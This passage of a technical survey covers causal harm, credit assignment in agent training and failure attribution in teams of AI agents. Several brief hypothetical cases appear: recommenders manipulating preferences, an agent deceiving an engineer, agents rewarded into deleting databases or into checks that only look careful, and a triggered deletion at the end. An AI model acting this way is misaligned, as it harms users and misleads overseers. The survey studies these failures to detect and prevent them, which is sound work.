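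In their main counterexample to the causal account, a soldier is drowning and his officer does not attempt a rescue. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets us suppose that the officer attempted the rescue while holding fixed the fact that this other sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier then lives, so the officer's inaction counts as harming him, even though the soldier would have died either way.

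Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample to measuring harm against a default action. A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm, because the action matches the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the drug should then be compared with no treatment. That gives the right result, but only because someone recognised that the first default was unsuitable.

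Beckers and colleagues' account is more informative when people disagree about what the options were. In their example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Bob, the human driver, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's outcome has a value of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

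If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the car could have alerted him, it strictly harmed him. So Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether the car could have alerted him and what that would have achieved.

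### Acting on a measure of harm

Richens and colleagues use their definition of harm to choose actions, by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected benefit to the user. In one example, Alice invests $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give back her $80.

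An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never chooses the certain $10. It changes the size of the investment, or cancels it if it is averse enough to risk, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares its actions with leaving the investment alone. It chooses the certain $10 if it is averse enough to harm, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

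They also apply the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data. Lowering the dose from the most effective level can reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the treatment's effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. Avoiding this requires a causal model of that environment.

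*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) sets a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it. It studies software that helps a human expert classify cases. The software can cause harm only in cases the expert would have classified correctly without help. A designer chooses the highest acceptable average harm and looks for settings that stay below it. This definition of harm starts from what experts did alone, whereas Richens and colleagues' definition starts from what they did with the software.

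### Changes in what people want

The baseline is especially hard to choose when an AI system changes people's preferences, because preferences also change without it. A recommender system, which selects the videos or articles a person sees, may get more clicks by shifting the person's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of past users to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", such as those that would occur without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for departing from them. In simulations, this prevented manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged. Outside a simulation, it is hard to estimate how preferences would shift without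 interference, because records of people's choices usually come from people already influenced by a recommender.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive instead of measuring the shift in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer marks some parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, as "delicate". Training rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through those parts, much as path-specific harm ignores chosen routes. A recommender trained this way gains nothing by changing a user's opinions, though it may still change them by accident. Similarly, if the engineer's beliefs were marked as delicate, the maintenance agent would gain nothing by deceiving the engineer with a false label. But if it mislabelled the volume by mistake, the engineer would still delete the data.

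## Credit in training: telling a good decision from good luck

A reward or penalty improves an agent only if training changes the decisions that earned it. Often the agent gets a single reward at the end of an *episode*, one complete attempt at a task, which may contain dozens of decisions. Training makes each decision more or less likely according to its *credit*, the share of the reward assigned to it.

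GRPO, a common method for training language models, gives every token in a run the same credit. It runs the same task several times and calculates each run's credit by subtracting the group's average reward from that run's reward. Suppose a maintenance agent attempts the same job four times and succeeds once. The successful run scores 1 and the average is 0.25, so every step in that run gets +0.75, including a pointless second check of the disk. Every step in the failed runs gets −0.25, including a sensible backup that the agent made before something else went wrong.

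These errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, because a pointless step is about as common in failures as in successes. This takes longer when more decisions share one reward. Zhang mentions a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. Zhang also describes an "echo trap" that other researchers found when they trained agents on whole-episode rewards. The agents came to repeat the same tool call with the same parameters, because the training signal was too noisy to separate useful exploration from repetition.

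### The advantage of an action

A better measure of credit compares an action with what the agent would usually have done. The *advantage* of action *a* in state *s* is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average total reward if the agent takes *a* in *s* and then follows its policy. *V*(*s*) is the average if the policy also chooses the action in *s*. Suppose the agent makes a backup before half of its jobs, and 90 per cent of jobs succeed with a backup and 60 per cent without one. *V* is then 0.75, so making a backup has an advantage of +0.15 and skipping it has an advantage of −0.15. These figures stay the same even if a particular job fails after the agent makes a backup.

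The advantage is a causal quantity, because *Q* describes what would follow if we set the action by hand. But it averages over everything that might have happened next, whereas the but-for test applies to one occasion. It also compares the action with what the agent usually does. If the agent always makes a backup, *Q* equals *V* and the backup has an advantage of 0, however many jobs it saves. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality rule similarly gave little credit to the gardener who waters the plants as usual. This does little harm in training, because an action the agent already takes every time doesn't need to become more likely.

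*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small game called SkillLuck to separate good decisions from good luck. The agent's first action chooses one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, whatever the agent does last. If the agent chooses at random throughout, the average reward is 0.5 on either branch.

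An agent that wins on the luck branch scores 0.5 more than average. If we use that difference as credit, the last action gets +0.5, although it had no effect on the chance of winning. That action's advantage is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the right credit. On the skill branch, the winning last action has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

The advantage is less helpful for the first action. While the agent chooses at random, both branches are worth 0.5, so choosing either has an advantage of 0. The skill branch will be worth 1 once the agent learns which last action is rewarded, but the advantage of choosing it can rise above 0 only after the agent has begun to learn this.

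### Earlier estimates of credit

Nobody can observe an advantage directly, because an episode shows what followed one action and not what would have followed the others. *Difference rewards*, which go back to work by Wolpert and Tumer around 2001, compare the actual result with the result if a default action had replaced one agent's action. This is a numerical version of the but-for test, and it fails in the same cases. If two agents send deletion requests and either request would be enough, each agent gets a difference reward of 0, so the reward doesn't discourage either request.

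In 2018, Foerster and colleagues applied counterfactual baselines to training several agents together. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that researchers in this tradition estimated the result of a different action instead of trying it, because returning to a decision in a physical environment means resetting the world, which is difficult at best.

Hindsight credit, introduced by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, works backwards from what happened. It divides the probability that the agent had chosen an action, given a later state, by the probability that the policy gave the action beforehand. A ratio above 1 means that the later state is evidence that the agent took the action. The method requires no rerun, but this evidence is different from evidence that the action made a difference. In SkillLuck, both branches end with the same observation, so the final state does not show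 which one the agent chose, and Li and colleagues report that the method fails. They also warn that papers in this area often use "counterfactual" for conditioning on later events, which is not Pearl's meaning.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li and colleagues propose four requirements for causal credit:

1. An action that did not affect the outcome gets no credit.
2. An action that did affect the outcome gets some credit.
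3. If two actions have equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable under a chosen *baseline policy* gets more credit.
4. If the baseline policy is the same, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

Their method starts with a recorded episode and a simulator. It picks a group of steps, replaces the actions at those steps with ones drawn from the baseline policy, and reruns the episode to see how much the total reward changes. It then averages these changes over many groups, using Shapley value weights, to calculate each action's credit. The credits add up to the actual reward minus the reward with every action replaced. Each rerun contributes to the estimate for every step, so the method does not need a separate set of reruns for each one.

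Suppose the agent in SkillLuck chooses at random and wins on the skill branch. If its own policy is the baseline, the procedure gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. The first action now gets some credit for leading to a branch where the right choice affected the outcome. On the luck branch, the credits for both actions average 0.

Replacing actions in groups also helps with overdetermination. Suppose an agent sends the same deletion request twice and loses the data, and the baseline policy never sends such requests. Replacing only one request changes nothing, but replacing both saves the data. If losing the data lowers the reward by 1 point, each request gets a credit of −1/2, whereas its difference reward would be 0.

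That result depends on the baseline. If the agent always sends both requests and its own policy is the baseline, the replacements are also deletion requests, so both requests get a credit of 0. Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline during training, so an agent has to hold back occasionally before it can learn to do so.

DoorKey, a game on a small grid, shows how much the baseline matters. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps by the best route. When the baseline is random behaviour, every step until the door is open gets nearly the same credit, because one mistake anywhere would probably have ruined the attempt. When the baseline is a navigator that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. The credit is split equally among picking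 up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, as with the baselines for side effects.

### When the coin is tossed again

The method also needs a rule for luck in the reruns. Li and colleagues assume that the random factors behind different states and actions are independent. A rerun keeps the recorded results until its state or action differs from the recorded episode, and then the simulator draws new ones.

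They point out that this assumption doesn't restrict the game itself, since it is consistent with any set of outcome probabilities. But many causal models fit the same probabilities, and they can imply different things about a particular episode, as the no-effect and constant-effect models of the maintenance jobs did. Assuming independence means choosing one of these models, in which a different last action on the luck branch would have meant a different coin toss.

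The last action can therefore still get credit for luck. If the coin is tossed at the last step, the procedure gives that action about +0.19 after a lucky win and −0.19 after an unlucky loss. These credits average 0 and are smaller in size than the +0.5 and −0.5 that the raw results would give. But the credits for a single episode would mislead anyone who read them as an account of what caused the win.

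The assumption also limits how much luck the method can cancel. In one of the paper's examples, a game pays 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent takes the better action. If the coin would land the same way whatever the agent did, the two actions' payoffs always differ by exactly 1. A simulator that tosses the coin again when the action changes will often give a difference of about 100 in either direction, unless the coin's result is already part of the recorded state.

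The method nevertheless trained well on small problems. In a 100-step version of SkillLuck, several of the ten rival methods matched or beat it when the rewards had no added noise. When Li and colleagues added random noise to every reward, their method beat all ten. In another game, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward was very noisy. Their method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58 per cent of runs for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for PPO, two standard training algorithms.

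A third game tests delayed rewards. The agent must make the correct choice at every step of a chain to earn the full reward, but at each step it can take a shortcut worth less than half as much. Every run began with one successful episode in memory. All the rival methods had failed by 15 steps, while the new method kept working on longer chains. To do so, it needed accurate credit and also had to revisit the parts of past episodes where credit was largest. Its performance fell on the longest chains, where random replacements almost always broke the sequence and the reruns earned nothing.

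On the chain, the method needed fewer episodes than its rivals, but it used 16 of these reruns for each episode and so needed no less simulation overall. It also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. All the training experiments used games with few states and actions.

### Rerunning an episode with the same luck

Surio and colleagues use their training method, TWICE, on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search engine and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so the only luck in an episode comes from how the language model samples its text. If the training program records that randomness, it can change one decision and rerun the episode with the same randomness afterward.

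At each turn the agent writes some reasoning and then either searches or answers. TWICE handles a turn in three steps:

1. Draw an alternative turn from the agent's policy, using fresh sampling noise.
2. Continue the episode from there, using the original noise for all later turns.
3. Subtract the new episode's score from the original score.

On average, this difference equals the advantage of the original turn, whether the later turns keep the same noise or use fresh noise. Keeping the noise makes each comparison more informative.

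Suppose one search query leads to a correct answer 55 per cent of the time and the alternative 45 per cent (invented figures). The two results are independent if each query has separate luck, but if the luck is perfectly shared, the better query succeeds whenever the worse one does.

| Result of one comparison | Separate luck | Perfectly shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better query succeeds | 30% | 10% |
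| Both succeed or both fail | 50% | 90% |
| Only the worse query succeeds | 20% | 0% |

The average difference is 0.1 in both columns, but with separate luck one comparison in five favours the worse query. The variance of the difference is about 0.5 with separate luck and 0.09 with shared luck. In general, sharing the luck multiplies the variance by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results. Surio and colleagues prove that, with separate luck, detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many comparisons. With shared luck, it takes about ten times as many if reversals are rare.

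Sharing noise works best for decisions that barely matter. A small change to a query leaves the probabilities of later tokens almost the same, so the same noise usually selects the same tokens and the two episodes end alike. An important decision makes the episodes diverge, so they have less luck in common. In the experiments, *ρ* was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with the largest effects.

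The program also has to keep the noise aligned when the alternative query has a different length. TWICE labels the noise by turn, line and position within the line, so the two episodes realign at the next line. With one random seed for the whole episode instead, the average *ρ* fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

### How much the shared luck helped

Surio and colleagues trained two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The figures are average percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference.

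| Training method | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| Reruns with separate luck | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 |

TWICE improved on GRPO by 5.3 and 4.5 points. Reruns with separate luck achieved about half of that gain with the same number of generated tokens. Shared luck accounts for only some of the rest, because TWICE also favours rerunning decisions where the two results are likely to differ and the rerun needs little computation. Keeping that rule but using separate luck lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5 points. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but GRPO with twice as many runs gained only 0.7 points, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

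To check the credit itself, the researchers estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions made by the smaller model, using 128 reruns for each. Among decisions whose advantage was not close to 0, GRPO gave credit with the wrong sign in 31.8 per cent of cases, reruns with separate luck in 21.7 per cent, and TWICE in 6.9 per cent.

TWICE still relies partly on the whole-episode reward. Each turn's credit is GRPO's figure plus the difference from the rerun, if there was one, so a wasted search in a lucky run can still get some credit. Removing GRPO's part lowered the score by 1 point. The method also gives one figure for a whole turn, so it cannot separate good reasoning from a bad query in the same turn.

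TWICE depends mainly on tools responding to a rerun as they did originally. Surio and colleagues tested it without this consistency by randomly replacing 30 per cent of the retrieved passages. The average *ρ* fell to 0.36, but TWICE still beat reruns with separate luck by 1.7 points. Their tests used at most eight searches per question, far fewer than the steps in many software tasks.

### Why training needs less than an investigation

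When an investigator asks what an agent would have done without a hidden instruction, the answer can depend on which sampling method the modeller assumes. TWICE uses Gumbel-max sampling, but Surio and colleagues prove that its credit is correct on average however the noise links the two episodes. Sharing the noise differently would change only individual comparisons and perhaps the variance. For the same reason, the independence assumption of Li and colleagues is fairly harmless in training.

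A developer training an agent therefore does not need to know whether a particular action caused a particular outcome, which is what an investigator most needs to know. The developer wants to know whether an action tends to help in similar situations, and can average over thousands of episodes to find out. The owner of a lost database has only one episode to examine, and even the most accurate training credits would not show that a particular command caused the loss.

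Averaging also helps when an agent acts reasonably on bad information. Suppose the documentation wrongly describes a live volume as a test copy, and the agent deletes it. Rerunning that episode gives the deletion a large negative credit. But if the documentation is nearly always right, deletions that follow it get positive credit in most other episodes, and the agent learns to rely on it as much as it deserves. With few episodes, one such accident could teach the agent the wrong lesson. Zhang reports that most current methods do not distinguish a poor choice from missing information, or from a sensible attempt to get more of it.

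### Imagined alternatives

Many agents work in settings where nobody can rerun an episode. An agent can't take back an email it has sent, and a customer who has already answered a question won't answer it again as if for the first time. Even in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computer system, resetting the environment can take minutes. When rerunning is impossible or slow, developers have to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

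*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small model trained for the purpose. Its agent answers business questions for an online retailer, and a separate policy shortens old tool results to save space. If the policy removes something the agent needs later, the agent has to call the tool again. The small model predicts how much harm each cut does compared with keeping the result in full. In held-out episodes, its predicted number of repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual number. The researchers also ran some of the alternatives, and the credit scores correlated with the measured effects. As a precaution, training ignores the predictions for the first 20 episodes and always includes a simpler penalty that all the shortened results share equally.

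Other methods use a language model to generate the alternatives. Zhang describes HCAPO, a method from March 2026 in which a language model reads the finished episode, including its result, and writes alternative continuations for each turn. The training program uses these continuations to assign credit. This requires no simulator, and a language model can take into account qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a message to a customer was clear.

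Zhang warns that such a score is *model-relative*, meaning that it depends on a particular model's prediction of what would have happened otherwise. The same decision may get different credit with a different model or default action. Knowing the result also doesn't show whether a decision caused it. Suppose the agent checks a status page before a job that succeeds. A language model trained on many accounts of careful engineers may predict that the job would have failed without the check, even if the page was blank that night. The agent would then learn to make checks that look careful. Zhang adds that a model may also overrate its own steps when it both acts and judges.

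Imagined alternatives may still improve training, and Zhang does not say otherwise. Researchers should compare them with real reruns wherever some are possible, as Lin and colleagues did, and claim no more than the comparison supports. Without that comparison, a good final score shows that the training worked, but not that it credited the right decisions.

Teams of language-model agents are a promising setting for real reruns. *The Trace Is the State* argues that these teams work largely in text, so a program can return to an earlier message and continue from there, but that researchers brought over the habit of predicting alternatives from physical environments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, found only one that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

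A coarser approach is to remove a whole agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a team's result with the result when one agent is missing, so that an agent cannot collect a shared reward for its partner's work. They tested this on mathematics problems with two agents, one that thinks and one that solves. The method often improved the results, but the gains varied between models and problem sets. Like difference rewards, it gives neither agent any credit when each could have solved the problem alone.

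### Accurate credit for the wrong reward

All these methods take the reward as given. Suppose a developer rewards the maintenance agent for the amount of disk space it frees, and the agent deletes a customer's database. The deletion freed the space, so a correct method must give it high credit. GRPO would spread that credit over every step in the episode, and the added noise would slow learning. An agent trained with accurate credit should therefore need less training to learn to delete databases.

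None of these papers tests this, but it follows from what they prove. Counterfactual Shapley credit leaves the optimal policy the same as under the original reward, and TWICE estimates the advantage under whatever reward the developer chose. In one TWICE experiment, the reward subtracted 0.05 from the score for each search. The agent trained with TWICE averaged 1.92 searches per question, compared with 2.41 for an agent trained by another method under the same reward, because comparisons with reruns that answered earlier had revealed unnecessary searches. It also scored higher overall. If the penalty had been too high, the same comparisons would have taught the agent to skip searches it needed.

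Accurate credit may at least make a bad reward easier to notice. GRPO assigns the same credit to every step of a successful episode. If one deletion command instead receives most of the credit, a developer can see which action is being rewarded, provided that someone looks before the agent has learned to repeat it.

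## The decisive error when a team of AI agents fails

A developer whose team of agents has failed at a task often has a single transcript and wants to know which step to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed giving this job to a language model, and built a benchmark called Who&When to test how well that works. For each failed run, the benchmark's answer key names the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, which they define as follows:

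1. Take one mistaken step in the failed run and replace it with a correct one.
2. Leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the later ones adjust.
3. If the run now succeeds, the step is a decisive error.
4. If several steps qualify, choose the earliest.

This is the but-for test with an added rule that picks the earliest of the causes the test finds. The rule gives a developer one place to start, but coming first does not make an error more of a cause than the others.

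The definition also leaves open how later agents behave once a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues say the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this also corrects any independent mistakes made later, so a step can count as decisive even if the real agents would still have failed for another reason. If the later agents instead behave as they normally would, the definition has the but-for test's usual problem with overdetermination. A run with two errors, each enough to make it fail, has no decisive error, because correcting either one alone would not prevent the failure.

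*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of a decisive error to failures caused by more than one error, by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps if an answer can be partly right. But if a run can only pass or fail, and either of two errors is enough to make it fail, the run still fails when only one is corrected.

### From the first scores to those of 2026

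Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and researchers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the teams.

In 2025, the best language-model judges identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Later methods score much higher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure backwards through the messages that led to it and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have saved the run.

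*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a team looks for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly outputs Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing where the information came from leads back to the program, which was right, but comparing the agent's message with the program's output shows that the agent introduced the error.

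These are the percentages of runs in which each method found the labelled step without seeing the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Hand-designed team | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| One question about the whole log, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| One question about the whole log, as reported by Guo and colleagues | 24.1 | 50.0 |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 32.8 | 50.0 |
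| Guo and colleagues' method | 31.0 | 54.0 |

Much of the improvement may come from the model that answers the question. The model Guo and colleagues used, Jev, chooses among fixed options and scored 50 per cent on the generated teams before they added their own checks.

*ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run. Each altered run was kept only if it then failed. The original run succeeded without the error, which is direct evidence that the error made a difference, so the benchmark doesn't rely on experts' guesses about what would have happened. But the label names only the agent with the inserted error, even if a reviewer later in the run should have caught it.

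On three parts of this benchmark, Guo and colleagues found the planted step in 80.9, 65.4 and 56.6 per cent of runs. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, a progress log revealed the planted step, so Guo and colleagues had to remove that log before testing.

### The step after which failure was inevitable

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error differently. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the run was still recoverable when the mistake occurred, so the decisive step is the one where that agent missed it.

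Suppose a team has to free up disk space, and its log reads as follows:

1. The planner asks for a list of unused volumes.
2. The researcher misreads an access log and lists a customer's live database as unused.
3. The planner copies the list into a deletion plan.
4. The reviewer, whose job is to check every volume against the access log, approves the plan without checking.
5. The operator deletes the volumes, including the database.

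Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is step 2, because a correct list would have saved the database and no earlier correction would have. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it is step 4, because the reviewer could still have caught the mistake and was supposed to. A developer will work on how the researcher reads logs if they accept the first answer, or on the reviewer if they accept the second.

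Whether the loss was inevitable after step 4 depends on which agent had which job. The operator could also have refused at step 5, so the loss was inevitable only if we assume that agents without a duty to check won't check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the *origin*, the earliest step at which the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. In this log, the origin is step 2 under either definition of the decisive error.

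TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, with everything each agent read as well as what it wrote. Given the correct answer to the task and the ability to rerun the system, the best method found the right component in 66.7 per cent of runs and the right step in 33.3 per cent. Without reruns, accuracy in finding the step was 30.3 per cent, and withholding the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered it to about 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When runs, because those logs record only what the agents wrote.

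### Measuring where a run was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how a run's chance of success changed from step to step. They studied single coding agents, whose work they could restart from any step, and ran each restart many times. They call the step with the largest drop in that chance the decisive step. In a deterministic environment, the drop is the negative of the step's advantage, so it measures how much worse the step was than what the agent would usually have done.

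For the disk-space team, this measure can support either answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher gets the list wrong one time in ten, the reviewer catches a wrong list with some probability, and nothing else can go wrong.

| Chance of saving the database | Reviewer catches 90% of errors | Reviewer catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| After the wrong list | 0.90 | 0.10 |
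| After the reviewer's approval | 0 | 0 |
| Largest drop | Step 4 | Step 2 |

If the reviewer is reliable, the team loses the database mostly at step 4, as Chen and colleagues' definition implies. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the team almost certainly loses it at step 2, regardless of the reviewer's assigned role.

Shen and colleagues also located a *point of no return*, after which they could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 15 per cent. In their main experiment, it typically came six steps after the largest drop. Both the drop and the point of no return depend on the agent and the number of steps it has left, since another agent might have recovered. Similarly, *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers did not see the agent recover.

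The judges' answers rarely matched the measurements. Four language-model judges read 47 failed runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At about two-thirds of the labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success did not fall. Judges tended to choose a step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, but the largest drop often came earlier, when the agent was only reading files. A human expert did little better, with no fall in the chance of success at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps tested.

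The errors matter if someone acts on the labels. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting runs at the measured points would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44 to 57 per cent, assuming the policy left successful runs alone. Restarting where a judge placed the mistake would lower the rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because judges also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. But each set of measurements took about 331 partial reruns.

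Many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for as much as half of the lost chance of success. Simulations suggested that, even with all those reruns, the method would identify the exact step with the largest drop in the chance of success only 28 per cent of the time.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. Three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed on up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web before writing code, while another accepts the opposite order. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. Language models, when asked several times, gave a range of answers similar to the experts'. The paper attributes the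 models' poor scores elsewhere to benchmarks that allow only one right answer.

This explains some of the low scores, but agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that experts and models can both choose a step that looks wrong but didn't affect the outcome. When experts disagree about which strategy was right, a rerun can show whether the other strategy would have helped.

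### How Audita divides responsibility

Du and Chen object to looking for one culprit at all. Two sufficient commands, a command that arrived too late and a supervisor who did nothing all need an answer that a single name can't give. Their system, Audita, produces a separate finding for each party in five stages:

1. **Record.** Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect each message should have. The system seals the messages in a log that reveals later changes.
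2. **Effect.** It checks whether each command took effect and contributed to the outcome. A deletion command that reached an empty volume drops out here.
3. **Grade.** It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages, and to required actions that nobody took. Each party gets a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1.
4. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.
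5. **Duty.** It checks whether each party broke a duty that someone had registered beforehand. It finds a party culpable only if that party both broke a duty and was a cause.

The signatures matter because a party to a dispute may alter the log. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed record because they failed verification. Deleting entries made the findings less precise, and Audita reported whose entries were missing.

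In the disk-space case, the causal grade alone does not distinguish between the four agents. Each gets a 1, because the database would have survived if the researcher had read the log correctly, the planner had left the volume out, the reviewer had checked, or the operator had refused. Audita labels an agent a *conduit* if it faithfully passed on what it received, as the planner and the operator did. The finding on duty then identifies the researcher, which read the log but produced a list that contradicted it, and the reviewer, which skipped a required check.

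Audita can also report a breach without responsibility for the loss, as it does for the supervisor who left the console during a deletion that was too fast to stop.

### How well it did, and by whose standard

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team that solves school mathematics problems. A planner sets out the work, three solvers each produce an answer, an aggregator combines the answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. They planted faults and measured *responsibility error*, the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the correct ones.

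| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge naming one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the finding on duty | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Nearly all the failures had more than one cause. Typically a solver made an error, and the team would still have succeeded if the aggregator had done its duty. Du and Chen report that 95 to 98 per cent of failures were joint in this way across three sets of problems, but their counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, and the second is only 91 per cent. They find a similar pattern in Who&When, where in 58.7 per cent of runs a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and the label named another agent.

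These results depend on Du and Chen's own standard, which sets the correct degrees by combining the causal grade with the registered duties. The judge did not apply that standard and could name only one party, so it was bound to lose points on every joint failure. Without the finding on duty, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. The experiment shows that naming one party leaves out much of what counts under a duty-based standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

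In another test, Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties. This reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that a verdict must include the standard used to reach it. For example, if the disk-space reviewer's job was only to check the plan's formatting, approving the list did not breach that duty, though it was just as much a cause of the loss.

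Their second benchmark, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a building where several robots work, including cases of overdetermination, preemption, omissions and chains of delegation. Audita's error was 0 on all of them, while the judge's averaged about 0.3. The researchers found the correct degrees by rerunning the simulator and applying much the same definitions as Audita, so the perfect score mainly shows that Audita computes those definitions correctly. They based the accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, except for overdetermination, which appeared in none of the records and came from legal and philosophical writing.

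Reading a transcript may not be enough to tell what caused an accident. In each of two simulated accidents, two agents send commands that would each cause the accident. In one, a safety lock stops the second command from taking effect. The transcripts are identical, so any method that reads only the transcript gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one.

The test with the clearest result used accidents that no agent had caused. The language-model judge named a culprit every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none", while Audita never named one. The judge was an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, but newer models have a related fault. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

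Audita needs a system it can rerun and a record of everything the agents told each other. On the Who&When logs, which don't allow reruns, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of runs, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent when the same model was asked in the usual ways. The search also slows as the number of possible causes grows, taking about a second with 8 and a minute with 14.

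### Making an innocent agent a cause

Even a perfect record leaves a problem for any method that assigns blame by causation alone. Suppose the first agent posts a routine status message every night. The second agent adopts a policy of deleting the customer's database if it sees that message, and behaving normally if it doesn't. Let *S* be 1 if the first agent posts the message:

*S* = 1
*B* = *S*
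*L* = *B*

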